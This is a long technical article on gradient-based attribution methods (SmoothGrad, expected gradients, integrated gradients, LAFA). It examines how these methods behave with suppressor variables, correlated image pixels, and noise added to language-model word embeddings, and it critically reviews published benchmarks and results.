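On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting s, but x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). In a medical example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also need a noise measurement from an unaffected region. An attribution map may then highlight both regions.

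The suppressor is useful only because it is correlated with the other feature, here at 0.71. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general case in which only the first feature contains the target. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations a and b and correlation c, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −ca/b. If c = 0, the second feature, the suppressor, gets no weight. If c = 0.8 and a = 2.5b, its weight is twice the size of the first feature's, so a ranking by gradient would put the suppressor first.

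In the simpler example, three inputs with the same signal, s = 1, receive these attributions:

| Disturbance d | Input (x₁, x₂) | SmoothGrad | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, −2) |
| −1 | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

SmoothGrad returns the weights at any σ. Expected gradients depend on the disturbance, and in the last row they give all the credit to x₂. There, the disturbance cancels the signal in x₁ and leaves x₁ at its average value, so the model's output of 1 comes entirely from the correction. Conditional Shapley values are less extreme but don't solve the problem. If s and d are normally distributed, they are (1.25, −0.25) for the input (3, 2).

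Wilming and colleagues find that integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP also credit the suppressor, x₂. Their formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which can't be right because the attribution in a linear model is the weight times the feature's distance from its reference value. Their conclusion still holds, because x₂ gets a nonzero attribution whenever it differs from its reference value.

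Whether this is an error again depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that influence a model from features that have a statistical relation to the target. x₂ is important by the first standard, and its attribution is a false positive only by the second. Even the second standard is debatable, since x₂ provides information about s once x₁ is known. Crediting the noise measurement would mislead a doctor looking for the diseased region of the brain, but an engineer who removed that measurement because it is unrelated to epilepsy would make the predictions worse.

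For a linear model, calculating each feature's covariance with the model's output over the whole data set can help identify suppressors. A feature with a large attribution but zero covariance is probably there to cancel something. In the example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Wilming and colleagues show that it is also zero for the suppressor in their general case.

This check fails when features matter only in combination. Gjølbye and colleagues construct a case with two signals, s₁ and s₂, where the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. None of them correlates with the label, although the first two contain the signals. The score (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, and its derivative with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂. For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor ranks above x₁. SmoothGrad gives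 the same three numbers at any σ, because the score's gradient is linear in the input and the noise averages out. Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal to remove the credit given to suppressors.

### Shapes on a correlated background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image benchmarks in which background pixels act as suppressors. Each 64 by 64 pixel grey image contains one or two figures made of four squares, shaped like a T or an L, on a noisy background. The noise is independent for every pixel in the white version, and blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels in the correlated version, so that pixels 10 apart have a correlation of 0.78. A third version uses ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. On the correlated background, a pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same background value as a pixel just inside it, so subtracting one from the other reveals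 the shape, as x₁ − x₂ reveals the signal.

In this benchmark, a good explanation marks only the pixels that belong to the shapes. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on those pixels. A second score uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to cover the shapes exactly. To compute precision, one takes as many top-ranked pixels as the shapes contain and counts how many of them belong to the shapes.

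The comparison covered sixteen methods, including raw gradients, integrated gradients and Captum's GradientShap, but not SmoothGrad. GradientShap ran with an all-zero image as its only reference, so it gave a rough estimate of integrated gradients rather than expected gradients. Clark and colleagues applied the methods to a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and plotted the score distributions.

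| Task | What determines the class | Strength of the shape (white, correlated) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left or L at bottom right | 0.03, 0.02 | Scores similar for all three models |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape multiplies the background | 0.64, 0.04 | Most methods better than in the rigid task |
| Rigid | T or L in a random position and rotation | 0.575, 0.375 | Largest fall in importance mass accuracy on the correlated background |
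| XOR | Whether a T and an L have the same or opposite sign | 0.1, 0.1 | Edge detector beats nearly all methods on the correlated background |

In most combinations of task and model, scores were lower and more spread out on the correlated background than on the white one. Differences between methods were mostly small, and GradientShap scored much like Deep SHAP and a sampling estimate of Shapley values. The edge detector, a Laplace filter that does not use the network, beat nearly all methods in the rigid task with a correlated background.

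The comparison between backgrounds is partly confounded because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached at least 80% accuracy. As a result, the correlated images also contain fainter shapes in three of the four tasks. Only the background changes in the XOR task. Still, the linear task gives good evidence that models use the background to cancel noise, since accuracy rose from about 90% on the white background to nearly 100% on the correlated one even though the shapes were fainter.

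A model that subtracts the background has to depend on pixels outside the shape, so an accurate explanation of it shows those pixels and scores lower on the benchmark. The edge detector does well because the benchmark rewards finding the shape, whether or not the network used it. Clark and colleagues warn that credit for background pixels can give people wrong ideas about how a model works, but it is more likely to mislead them about the data, as with the random patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

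### What masking tests measure

Many evaluations avoid the need for a known answer by masking features and recording how the model's output changes. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* does this with two synthetic data sets, both with linear targets. Correlated Groups 60 contains groups of three features with a correlation of 0.99, while the features in Independent Linear 60 are independent.

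The first of the 18 metrics replaces features with their averages one at a time, starting with the one whose attribution is least positive. If the attributions correctly identify which features push the output up, the output rises as the others are replaced, and the area under the curve is large. Other metrics ignore the sign and rank features by the size of their attributions.

| Method | Signed, correlated | Signed, independent | Absolute, correlated | Absolute, independent |
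|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.731 | 4.096 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.667 | 4.055 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
| Raw gradient | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.838 | 0.902 |
| Random ranking | 0.033 | −0.152 | 0.593 | 0.470 |

On the signed metric, expected gradients score less than 2% higher than integrated gradients on the correlated data and 1% higher on the independent data. This difference is too small to suggest that expected gradients handle correlation especially well. The lower scores on the correlated data also don't show that correlation did harm, because the best achievable score depends on the data and the model.

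Raw gradients score near chance on the signed metric, which tests each feature's contribution, because they measure only sensitivity. Suppose a model has weights (2, −1), both features average 0, and the input is (−1, −1). The contributions are −2 and +1. The gradient ranks x₁ as the most positive feature, but keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 2. A feature with a positive weight raises the output only when it is above its average, which is true about half the time, so gains and losses cancel over the test set. When the metric ignores sign, the gradient does well because all features vary by similar amounts, so a large weight usually means a large contribution.

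Correlation explains little of this, because the independent data give the same pattern. SmoothGrad would presumably do no better on these data, because the gradient is nearly constant. In Mamalakis and colleagues' climate benchmark, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions, compared with about 0.8 for integrated gradients and gradient × input.

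Masking tests can confirm unstable credit and false positives as easily as they confirm any other attribution. In the thermometer model with weights (10, −9) and input (2, 2), replacing x₂ with its average of 0 raises the output from 2 to 20, which exactly matches x₂'s attribution of −18. In the suppressor example, masking x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and masking x₁ raises it to 2. These results correctly describe how the models behave. Wilming and colleagues prove for their general case that a masking test credits the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. So a high masking score is evidence that an attribution follows the model, but it doesn't show that the highlighted features are related to the target.

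Comparing two kinds of masking gives some information about correlation. Six of the 18 metrics that Erion and colleagues used fill a masked feature with an estimate based on the remaining ones. For the thermometers, this would restore x₂ to 2 and leave the output unchanged, whereas masking with the average changes the output to 20. For the suppressor model at (3, 2), the output is 3 when x₂ is replaced with its average and 1.5 when it is estimated from x₁. A large gap between the two outputs suggests that the model relies on a difference between correlated features, which may be arbitrary or useful. Retraining the model helps to show which. The thermometer weights depend on where training starts, while the suppressor weights return to (1, −1) every time because the data determine them. Attributions that stay the same across retrained models can therefore still contain false positives.

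## Explaining image models when neighbouring pixels are correlated

Both SmoothGrad and expected gradients compute gradients at images that don't look like photographs. SmoothGrad adds noise, which hides fine detail but hardly changes large shapes. Expected gradients blend two images, which keeps the detail looking natural but lays the objects in one image over those in the other.

### What pixel noise does to a photograph

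We can break any picture down into wave patterns, from broad ones that make one side brighter than the other to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture.

In photographs, broad patterns are far stronger than fine ones. The blog post *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) measures this on Imagenette and finds that the power of a pattern falls with its spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f^2.45. In an image 224 pixels wide, f runs from 1 to 112, so the finest patterns have about 100,000 times less power than the broadest. White noise, the kind SmoothGrad adds, has equal power at every frequency. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, show that adding such noise therefore destroys edges and other fine details well before large structures and overall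 colour.

Suppose the brightness of a 224 by 224 greyscale picture has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and we add noise with σ = 0.15. If the picture follows the power law above, the noise is stronger than the picture in every pattern that repeats at intervals of less than about 6.5 pixels. These patterns make up more than 90% of the frequencies but hold only about 8% of the picture's variance. Individual photographs depart from the law, so these figures describe an average.

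The effect on a whole region is small because independent errors cancel. The noise in the average brightness of m pixels is σ/√m:

| Region | Noise in its average brightness | In grey levels (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.15 | 38 |
| 8 × 8 patch | 0.019 | 4.8 |
| 32 × 32 patch | 0.0047 | 1.2 |

By contrast, the noise in the difference between two neighbouring pixels is 0.21, while the natural difference is only about 0.06 for the pair in the first section.

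SmoothGrad can therefore miss a network's heavy dependence on a large part of the picture. For example, the score f = ReLU(m − 0.6) rises only once m, the average brightness of a 32 by 32 pixel ear, exceeds 0.6. If m is 0.5 in the photograph, the noise would have to shift it by 21 standard deviations to reach that threshold, so SmoothGrad gives zero for all 1,024 pixels, however many copies it averages. Brighter light on the animal could easily raise m above 0.6. For the noise to move m by 0.1 in a typical copy, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values.

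SmoothGrad does better where the score responds smoothly. The sum of its entries over the ear is the rate at which the blurred model's score changes as the whole ear brightens slightly. But we can infer little from this rate about what would happen to the score if the ear became much brighter, moved or disappeared.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that independent noise is also the reason SmoothGrad maps look smooth, because it stops the network from relying on a single pixel in a correlated group. This is right for some networks. If a max-pooling step receives two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.51 and 0.50, the raw gradient gives all the credit to the first. With σ = 0.15, either can be the larger one, and SmoothGrad gives them 0.52 and 0.48. But if the network has a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0 on its neighbour, SmoothGrad returns 1 and 0 at any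 noise level, because the noise doesn't change the weights. SmoothGrad can therefore spread credit only when the credit depends on which pixel is larger.

Correlating the noise between pixels isn't enough to make a realistic picture. In *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, Randono (2025) generated white noise with the same average and spread at each pixel as a set of photographs, and it looked nothing like them. When he also matched the photographs' balance of broad and fine patterns, the noise looked like clouds.

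### Double exposures

The midpoint between a photograph of a dog and one of a bus shows the bus through a half-transparent dog. A camera would not produce this picture in a single exposure, although its balance of broad and fine patterns is normal. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the power at every spatial frequency, which lowers the contrast to about 71% of its original level but leaves the slope of the power law unchanged. Expected gradients draws the mixing weight α uniformly between 0 and 1, so 60% of the points it uses contain at least a fifth of each picture.

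Blends are a problem because the network's behaviour there can affect the attributions without ever affecting a real prediction. Let D and B be the amounts of dog and bus in a picture, each from 0 to 1, and let the score for "dog" be

f = D + cDB

If no training photograph contains both a dog and a bus, the second term is always zero in the data, and training doesn't determine c. But both are present along the line from a bus photograph to a dog photograph, so the attributions depend on c. They are 1 + c/2 for the dog and −c/2 for the bus. With c = 0 these are 1 and 0, with c = −1 they are both 1/2, and with c = 2 they are 2 and −1. They always sum to 1, so the completeness check cannot detect this dependence on c.

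Measuring the distance between images by their pixels tends to produce blends of the two. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compares paths between pairs of generated images. For both faces and animals, paths based on pixel differences passed through blends and artefacts midway, whereas paths based on a robust network's features changed gradually and realistically.

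In medical images, a blend may combine a patient's scan with an anatomically unrelated one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* tests several kinds of reference on three sets of scans in which specialists outlined the diseased area. The score is the probability that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

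| Reference | Swallowing pressure maps | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Random noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 50 healthy versions of the input | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Training images, the usual choice for expected gradients, did worse than a black image on two of the three collections. The healthy versions share the patient's anatomy, so the points on the line look much more like real scans. Their advantage fits the idea that blends harm the attributions, but it is weak evidence because a healthy version differs from the input mainly in the diseased area, which pushes the attribution there whatever the network does. An all-white reference, which looks little like a real scan, scored 0.83 on the X-rays, slightly above every row in the table.

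### Dropping pixels instead of adding noise

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, argue that an explanation should average gradients over samples that follow the distribution of natural images. They replace SmoothGrad's noise with random deletion, keeping each pixel with probability 1 − p and otherwise setting it to zero. The map is the average absolute gradient over these samples. They reason that photographs are highly redundant, and that people can still recognise an object with 80% of the pixels missing.

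The theory uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the map reduces uncertainty about the input. Luo and colleagues conclude that mutual information is highest when the samples have the same distribution as natural images. Taken literally, this can't be right. If the samples were random photographs chosen without regard to the input, every input of a class would get the same map, and the map would reveal nothing about which input it explains. If only the pooled samples for all inputs have to match the distribution of natural images, then leaving each input unchanged satisfies the condition perfectly and gives the raw gradient. The derivation also assumes that pixels are independent and identically distributed, which describes white noise better than photographs.

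Dropping pixels also adds grain. If each pixel is set to black (zero) with probability p = 0.7, a mid-grey area with a value of 0.5 ends up with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.23. SmoothGrad's standard deviation at the usual noise level is 0.15. In 42% of neighbouring pairs, one pixel stays and the other turns black, so each sample is a dimmed photograph with strong noise that is independent between pixels. Also, 70% of the gradients averaged for a pixel come from samples where that pixel is black, so they mostly measure the effect of brightening a missing pixel.

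The networks may still treat samples with dropped pixels as more natural than noisy ones. Luo and colleagues fed 1,000 samples of each kind to a ResNet50 and projected its last internal features onto a plane. The samples with dropped pixels lay close to the photographs, and the noisy ones lay further away. The projection compares the directions of the feature lists rather than their lengths, so it could miss a general weakening of the network's response. They don't establish the mechanism behind the result.

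In the main test, on 100 ImageNet photographs, pixel dropping scored higher on mutual information than SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the raw gradient for every network. This is poor evidence that the maps are faithful, because a copy of the photograph would get the highest possible score without using the network. Luo and colleagues also used the same score to help choose their recommended range for p, 0.6 to 0.8. Like SmoothGrad, pixel dropping treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so it is best seen as a different disturbance to try alongside SmoothGrad.

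### Models trained on noisy images

Noisy images are out of distribution only for a network that was not trained on them. Smilkov and colleagues trained both an MNIST network and Inception on noisy images and got cleaner saliency maps from each.

A linear model with two neighbouring pixels shows why training noise helps when features are correlated. For noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

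E[(w₁(x₁ + ε₁) + w₂(x₂ + ε₂) − y)²] = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

If the pixels are always equal, the first term depends only on the sum of the weights, as with the two thermometers in the previous section. The second term also depends on how that sum is split. For weights that add up to 1, it is 0.5σ² for (0.5, 0.5), σ² for (1, 0) and 181σ² for (10, −9). Averaging two noisy pixels cancels part of the noise, so training with independent noise favours spreading the weight evenly. This changes the model itself, which makes the map smoother.

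Luo and colleagues report the opposite result. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet pictures with random noise of 0.1 to 0.3 and random changes in brightness, and the maps got worse. They think the network had learned to ignore the noise, but this is doubtful because a network that ignores pixel noise should have a steadier gradient. The network may instead have got worse at its task, since the fine-tuning covered only 5,000 batches of 8 pictures, or the brightness changes may be responsible. Both studies judged these maps by eye.

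*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* describes CIFAR-10 networks trained to give neighbouring pixels similar attributions. Under strong noise, these networks were more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones, although they were not trained on noisy images. Their accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.

When explaining a finished network, it therefore helps to know whether it was trained with pixel noise, and how much. If σ is within the range used in training, the gradients come from inputs the network has learned to handle. However, they still describe its response to pixel noise, so they don't show how it responds to large changes in whole parts of the image.

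### What changing pixels separately leaves out

Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels are causally independent. In practice, anyone can change one pixel of an image file without changing its neighbours, so it is reasonable to ask how the network would respond. The answer matters for pictures taken in poor light and for deliberate tampering with a few pixels.

It leaves out changes that affect many pixels together, such as a different pose. It also reveals little about what information the network needs, because a pixel's value can be predicted almost exactly from its neighbours. Chockler and colleagues' method works with larger regions. In one photograph, they found that part of a tennis player's shorts was enough for a ResNet50 to classify the image as "tennis racket", with a confidence of 0.25. Two regions that included parts of the racket reached only about 0.23. A SmoothGrad map might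 also highlight the shorts, but it could not show that they are sufficient on their own.

### Choosing σ and references for images

The usual 10% to 20% of the pixel range is a reasonable starting point for σ. Before computing a map, it helps to inspect a few noisy copies and record the network's score for each. If the score drops sharply, the gradients describe pictures the network no longer recognises, and σ should be lower. Comparing maps at 5%, 10% and 20% then shows which highlighted areas persist. The maps should differ somewhat. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* finds that the score tends to respond most rapidly to fine spatial patterns, so low noise levels tend to emphasise fine detail. To learn about a whole part of the image, it is better to cover, brighten or move it and rerun the network than to keep raising σ.

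For expected gradients on ordinary photographs, using a few hundred randomly chosen training images as references avoids a problem with a single reference, which gives no attribution to pixels that match its colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives some support for this. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the class score faster when the references were training images than with most other references. However, uniform random noise did about as well, and all the references performed similarly when the test removed a whole box around the centre of the attribution map.

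In scientific and medical images, the user should first check what a value of zero means. In the swallowing maps it means no pressure, which can itself be a sign of disease. Anh (2025) proposes giving more weight to references that suit the input. The attributions then explain the difference from a weighted average prediction. That average changes from one input to the next, which makes two attribution maps harder to compare.

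Several problems are visible in the maps themselves:

| Visible sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Grain that changes with the random seed | Too few samples | More samples |
| Grain that stays the same | σ too small, or a rough model | Higher σ |
| Outlines of objects that are not in the picture | Too few references | More references |
| Edges that closely copy the photograph | Multiplication by pixel values | The average gradient without multiplication |
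| An object with a blank area in one colour | Reference of the same colour | References with varied colours |
| Neighbouring pixels with large, opposite values | The model compares neighbours, or credit is unstable | Sums over small patches, or a retrained model |

The foreign outlines come from the factor x − x′, which contains the reference picture. Averaging n unrelated photographs reduces the contrast to about 1/√n of that of a single photograph. An average of 5 references keeps 45% of the contrast, enough for their shapes to show, and an average of 200 keeps 7%. The copied edges have a similar origin. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a border between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

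## Explaining text and audio models when words and samples are correlated

A pixel's brightness can change slightly but a word can't, so SmoothGrad and expected gradients change the numbers that represent words inside a language model. An audio recording already consists of numbers, but neighbouring samples often correlate even more strongly than neighbouring pixels.

### Noise on word embeddings

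A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The table lookup has no derivative (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*), so gradient methods have to start from the embeddings. Each entry of an embedding is then a feature. BERT-base, a common text classification model, has 768 entries per token (*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, 2025), so a sentence of 20 tokens has 15,360 features.

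SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each entry. In 768 dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about σ × √768 = 27.7σ. Whether that is large depends on how far apart the word embeddings are. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the angles between embeddings in eight language models and found that about 95% to 99.9% of pairs were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Two embeddings of equal length L at right angles are 1.41L apart.

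Suppose the 768 entries of an embedding are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The embedding's length L is then about 27.7s, and its largest and smallest entries are typically 6.4s apart. Noise at 15% of this range, a normal setting for photographs, has standard deviation σ = 0.96s, so the noise vector is almost as long as the embedding.

| Noise level σ | Distance to the original word | Distance to an unrelated word |
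|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 0.10L | 1.42L |
| 0.5s | 0.50L | 1.50L |
| 0.96s | 0.96L | 1.71L |

More noise moves the embedding away from its own word without bringing it closer to other words, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular word. The noise vector has length 27.7σ, but only about σ of that points towards or away from that word. A SmoothGrad map is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a similar word.

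The spacing between token embeddings also differs between models. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows that distances between embeddings go down to zero in a Llama model but cluster around a typical value in a Pythia model. In the Llama model, noise that is small compared with most distances can therefore be much larger than the distance between two nearly identical embeddings.

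SmoothGrad also draws the noise separately for each position, so the noise does not reflect grammar or reference. In the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", "His" refers to Dave, and "Palm" and "Coast" form one name. A noisy copy can blur "Dave" and leave "His" intact, or blur half of the city's name. If the model compares these words, its input contains mismatches that are rare in real text, much like the unusual difference that the two-feature model responded to.

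Correlated noise would help less with text and audio than with images. A covariance matrix describes correlations between fixed positions, which suits neighbouring pixels because they tend to have similar brightness in any image. It can't represent the link between a pronoun and the name it refers to, because the pronoun can follow the name after three tokens or after thirty.

### Limiting the noise

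*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) argues that even small changes to embeddings can push text off-distribution. Its method limits the noise and doesn't use gradients. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next word unchanged. It takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to one token at a time, and scores each token by how far the probability of the predicted word falls.

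Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared several noise levels on short factual prompts, using six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The faithfulness score is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's result to that of random attributions, so 0 is chance. Unscaled noise with σ = 1, Captum's default for SmoothGrad, scored 1.09 on average. Dividing the noise by its expected length raised the score to 1.72, and the searched limit raised it to 1.81. They write that their limit was consistently best, but the simpler scaling did better on both Gemma models, scoring 1.72 against 1.44 on one and 2.79 against 2.18 on the other.

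The faithfulness measure blanks out random parts of the embeddings, and the attribution determines how many. Noiser computes its scores in a similar way, so the measure probably favours it. In a different test, another language model was given only the top-ranked half of the words and had to guess the answer. It succeeded for 45% of the prompts with Noiser's ranking and 51% with that of occlusion, which removes parts of the input and records the change in output.

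Expected gradients did poorly in both tests. On the factual prompts, Gradient SHAP, a version of the method, scored 0.48 for faithfulness, compared with 0.59 for gradient × input, which needs only one backward pass. Gradient SHAP also scored lower on the two other tasks. Using its ranking, the second model predicted the answer correctly for 22% of the prompts, compared with 31% using the ranking from gradient × input.

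One likely reason is where expected gradients computes the gradients. It blends each token's embedding with that of the token in the same position in the reference, so it may blend "the" with "lawyer". If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, their midpoint has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and matches neither word.

### From 768 numbers to one score per word

A reader wants one score for "lawyer" rather than one for each of the 768 entries in its embedding. The rule for combining the entries' scores matters because the axes of an embedding are arbitrary. If we rotated all the embeddings and undid the rotation before the next calculation, the model would make exactly the same predictions, so a good word score should also stay the same.

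In this example, an embedding has two entries, the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), and the embedding minus its reference is (2, 1). The last column shows the score after a rotation of 45°.

| Rule | Score | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the gradient's entries | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Sum of gradient × difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of squares of gradient × difference | 0.52 | 0.15 |

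For SmoothGrad, the length of the averaged gradient is a sensible choice because it measures how much the blurred model's score can change when the embedding moves a small, fixed distance. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

For expected gradients and integrated gradients, adding up the entries keeps the sign and completeness. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, also adds up the entries, but uses gradient × input. When a model splits a word into several tokens, their scores can be added in the same way, as Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) do in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*.

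Zhang and colleagues sum the squared components of each word's attribution for every method they compare. This works for plain gradients, where it ranks words in the same order as the gradient's length does. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the scores lose their sign and depend on the choice of embedding axes.

Squaring also makes sampling error inflate the total. Suppose the exact SmoothGrad value of every entry is 0.01, and the sampled gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 noisy copies, each average has a standard error of 0.02. Its expected square is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005, five times the correct value. The errors no longer cancel when we add up the 768 entries, so a word with an erratic gradient can outrank one with a larger effect. To correct this, we can split the noisy copies into two halves, average the gradients in each half, multiply the two averages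 entry by entry, and add up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the result is correct on average.

### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on language models

*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to steer a language model by shifting its internal activations as it runs. The method finds the three tokens that most favour a good answer over a bad one, and the three that most favour the bad one. It replaces each group with a neutral reference and records how the activations change. From 50 such examples, it computes a direction in which to push the activations.

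They ran this procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different ways of choosing the tokens, and measured accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text:

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.47% | 52.66% | 67.29% | 52.81% |
| Raw gradient | 41.68% | 55.28% | 69.12% | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06% | 58.32% | 71.13% | 58.17% |
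| Integrated gradients | 47.37% | 60.94% | 70.94% | 59.75% |

Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients, which did best on two of the three tests and needed gradients at only five points on the line. SmoothGrad still closed 2.8 points of the 4.4-point gap between the raw gradient and integrated gradients, so smoothing helped despite the unrealistic embeddings.

The procedure suits integrated gradients because it replaces the chosen tokens with a reference, and integrated gradients estimate the effect of that change, whereas SmoothGrad estimates the effect of small changes. The paper doesn't give SmoothGrad's noise level or number of samples, and it describes the sum over embedding entries only for integrated gradients. If the same sum produced the SmoothGrad scores, they depended on the arbitrary axes of the embedding space. The comparison is good evidence about which method to use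 for this kind of steering, but weaker evidence about which one explains the model better.

Proietti and colleagues used attributions to compare two tasks: predicting the next word of a story, and predicting a reader's brain activity from the model's internal activations. The method they call SmoothGrad averages integrated gradients over five noisy copies of the input, with five points on each integration path. Their main finding, that the two tasks rely on largely different words, held for every attribution method they tried.

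Some details did depend on the method. In Llama3.2-1B, important words appeared at several separate distances from the end of the text, in an oscillating pattern. The pattern persisted with gradient × input but disappeared with SmoothGrad. It also disappeared with shorter texts and with a second set of stories, so Proietti and colleagues attribute it to noisy gradients amplifying an interaction with the particular text. In Mamba-1.4B, SmoothGrad showed a clear peak at the start of the text that integrated gradients did not.

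The shorter texts and the second set of stories are better evidence than SmoothGrad that the oscillation isn't a stable property of the model. Independent noise on every token could also hide a real pattern, such as one that depends on exact repetition of a word. The number of points on the line also fell from 20 to 5 when the noise was added, so the noise may not explain all of the difference.

### Averaging over similar sentences

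Real sentences keep their grammar and their references intact. Zhang and colleagues average over such sentences in a method called Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution (LAFA). It takes three steps:

1. find texts in the data set whose activations in one of the model's hidden layers are close to those of the explained text;
2. compute a score for every word in the explained text and in these neighbours, by default the sum of the squared gradient entries;
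3. raise the score of each word in the explained text if similar words scored highly in the neighbours.

For a word w with its own score m(w), the result is

LAFA(w) = m(w) + λ × (1/M) × Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) × Σₖ m(wᵢₖ) × sim(w, wᵢₖ)

Here M is the number of neighbours, Tᵢ is the length of neighbour i, and wᵢₖ is its kth word. The function sim measures how similar two words' embeddings are, and λ sets the weight of the neighbours. Unlike expected gradients, the method doesn't need corresponding words to be in the same position in each text.

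Zhang and colleagues tested it on models that identify relations between entities, such as a person and a place, and on a model that classifies film reviews. For the relation models, they measured how well the scores separated the words naming the entities from the other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the review model, they measured how well the scores correlated with people's ratings of how emotional each word is.

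| Method | NYT10 (relations) | WebNLG (relations) | SST-2 (reviews) | SST (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.949 | 0.670 | 0.441 | 0.430 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.960 | 0.664 | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| SHAP with similar texts as references | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| LAFA | 0.958 | 0.724 | 0.494 | 0.481 |

LAFA clearly outperforms SmoothGrad only on WebNLG. On the reviews, Zhang and colleagues applied LAFA to SmoothGrad scores rather than raw gradients, so the neighbours added only 0.01 to SmoothGrad's result. In a trial on 100 reviews, adding neighbours to the raw gradient made almost no difference. LAFA did better on a third task, estimating computer prices from descriptions, where masking the words it ranked highest increased the model's error more than masking those ranked highest by any other method.

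The low scores in the SHAP row are weak evidence about expected gradients. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the method averages the gradients along the lines but leaves out the multiplication by x − x′, so it measures sensitivity. They explain the low scores by arguing that a plain average over references is meaningless for text. That seems right for a position-by-position average, because it lines up an adjective in one sentence with a verb in another.

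Using real sentences avoids unrealistic inputs, but the explanation may not reflect what the model did with the original text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the raw gradient misses the memory size in a computer's description, and LAFA restores it because memory size matters in similar descriptions. If the model really ignored the memory size this time, the restored score would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method stays faithful because the model was trained on the same data, but a model can still use a word in one text and ignore it in another. LAFA is therefore better suited to learning which words matter for a type of text than to explaining one surprising prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also mislead when the data set has no informative neighbours.

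### Treating linked words as one feature

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler way to account for links between words. Captum lets the user choose the units of an explanation, such as tokens, phrases or sentences, and group several units into one feature. It replaces the whole group at once and gives it a single score. This works with methods that replace parts of the text, including occlusion and Shapley values.

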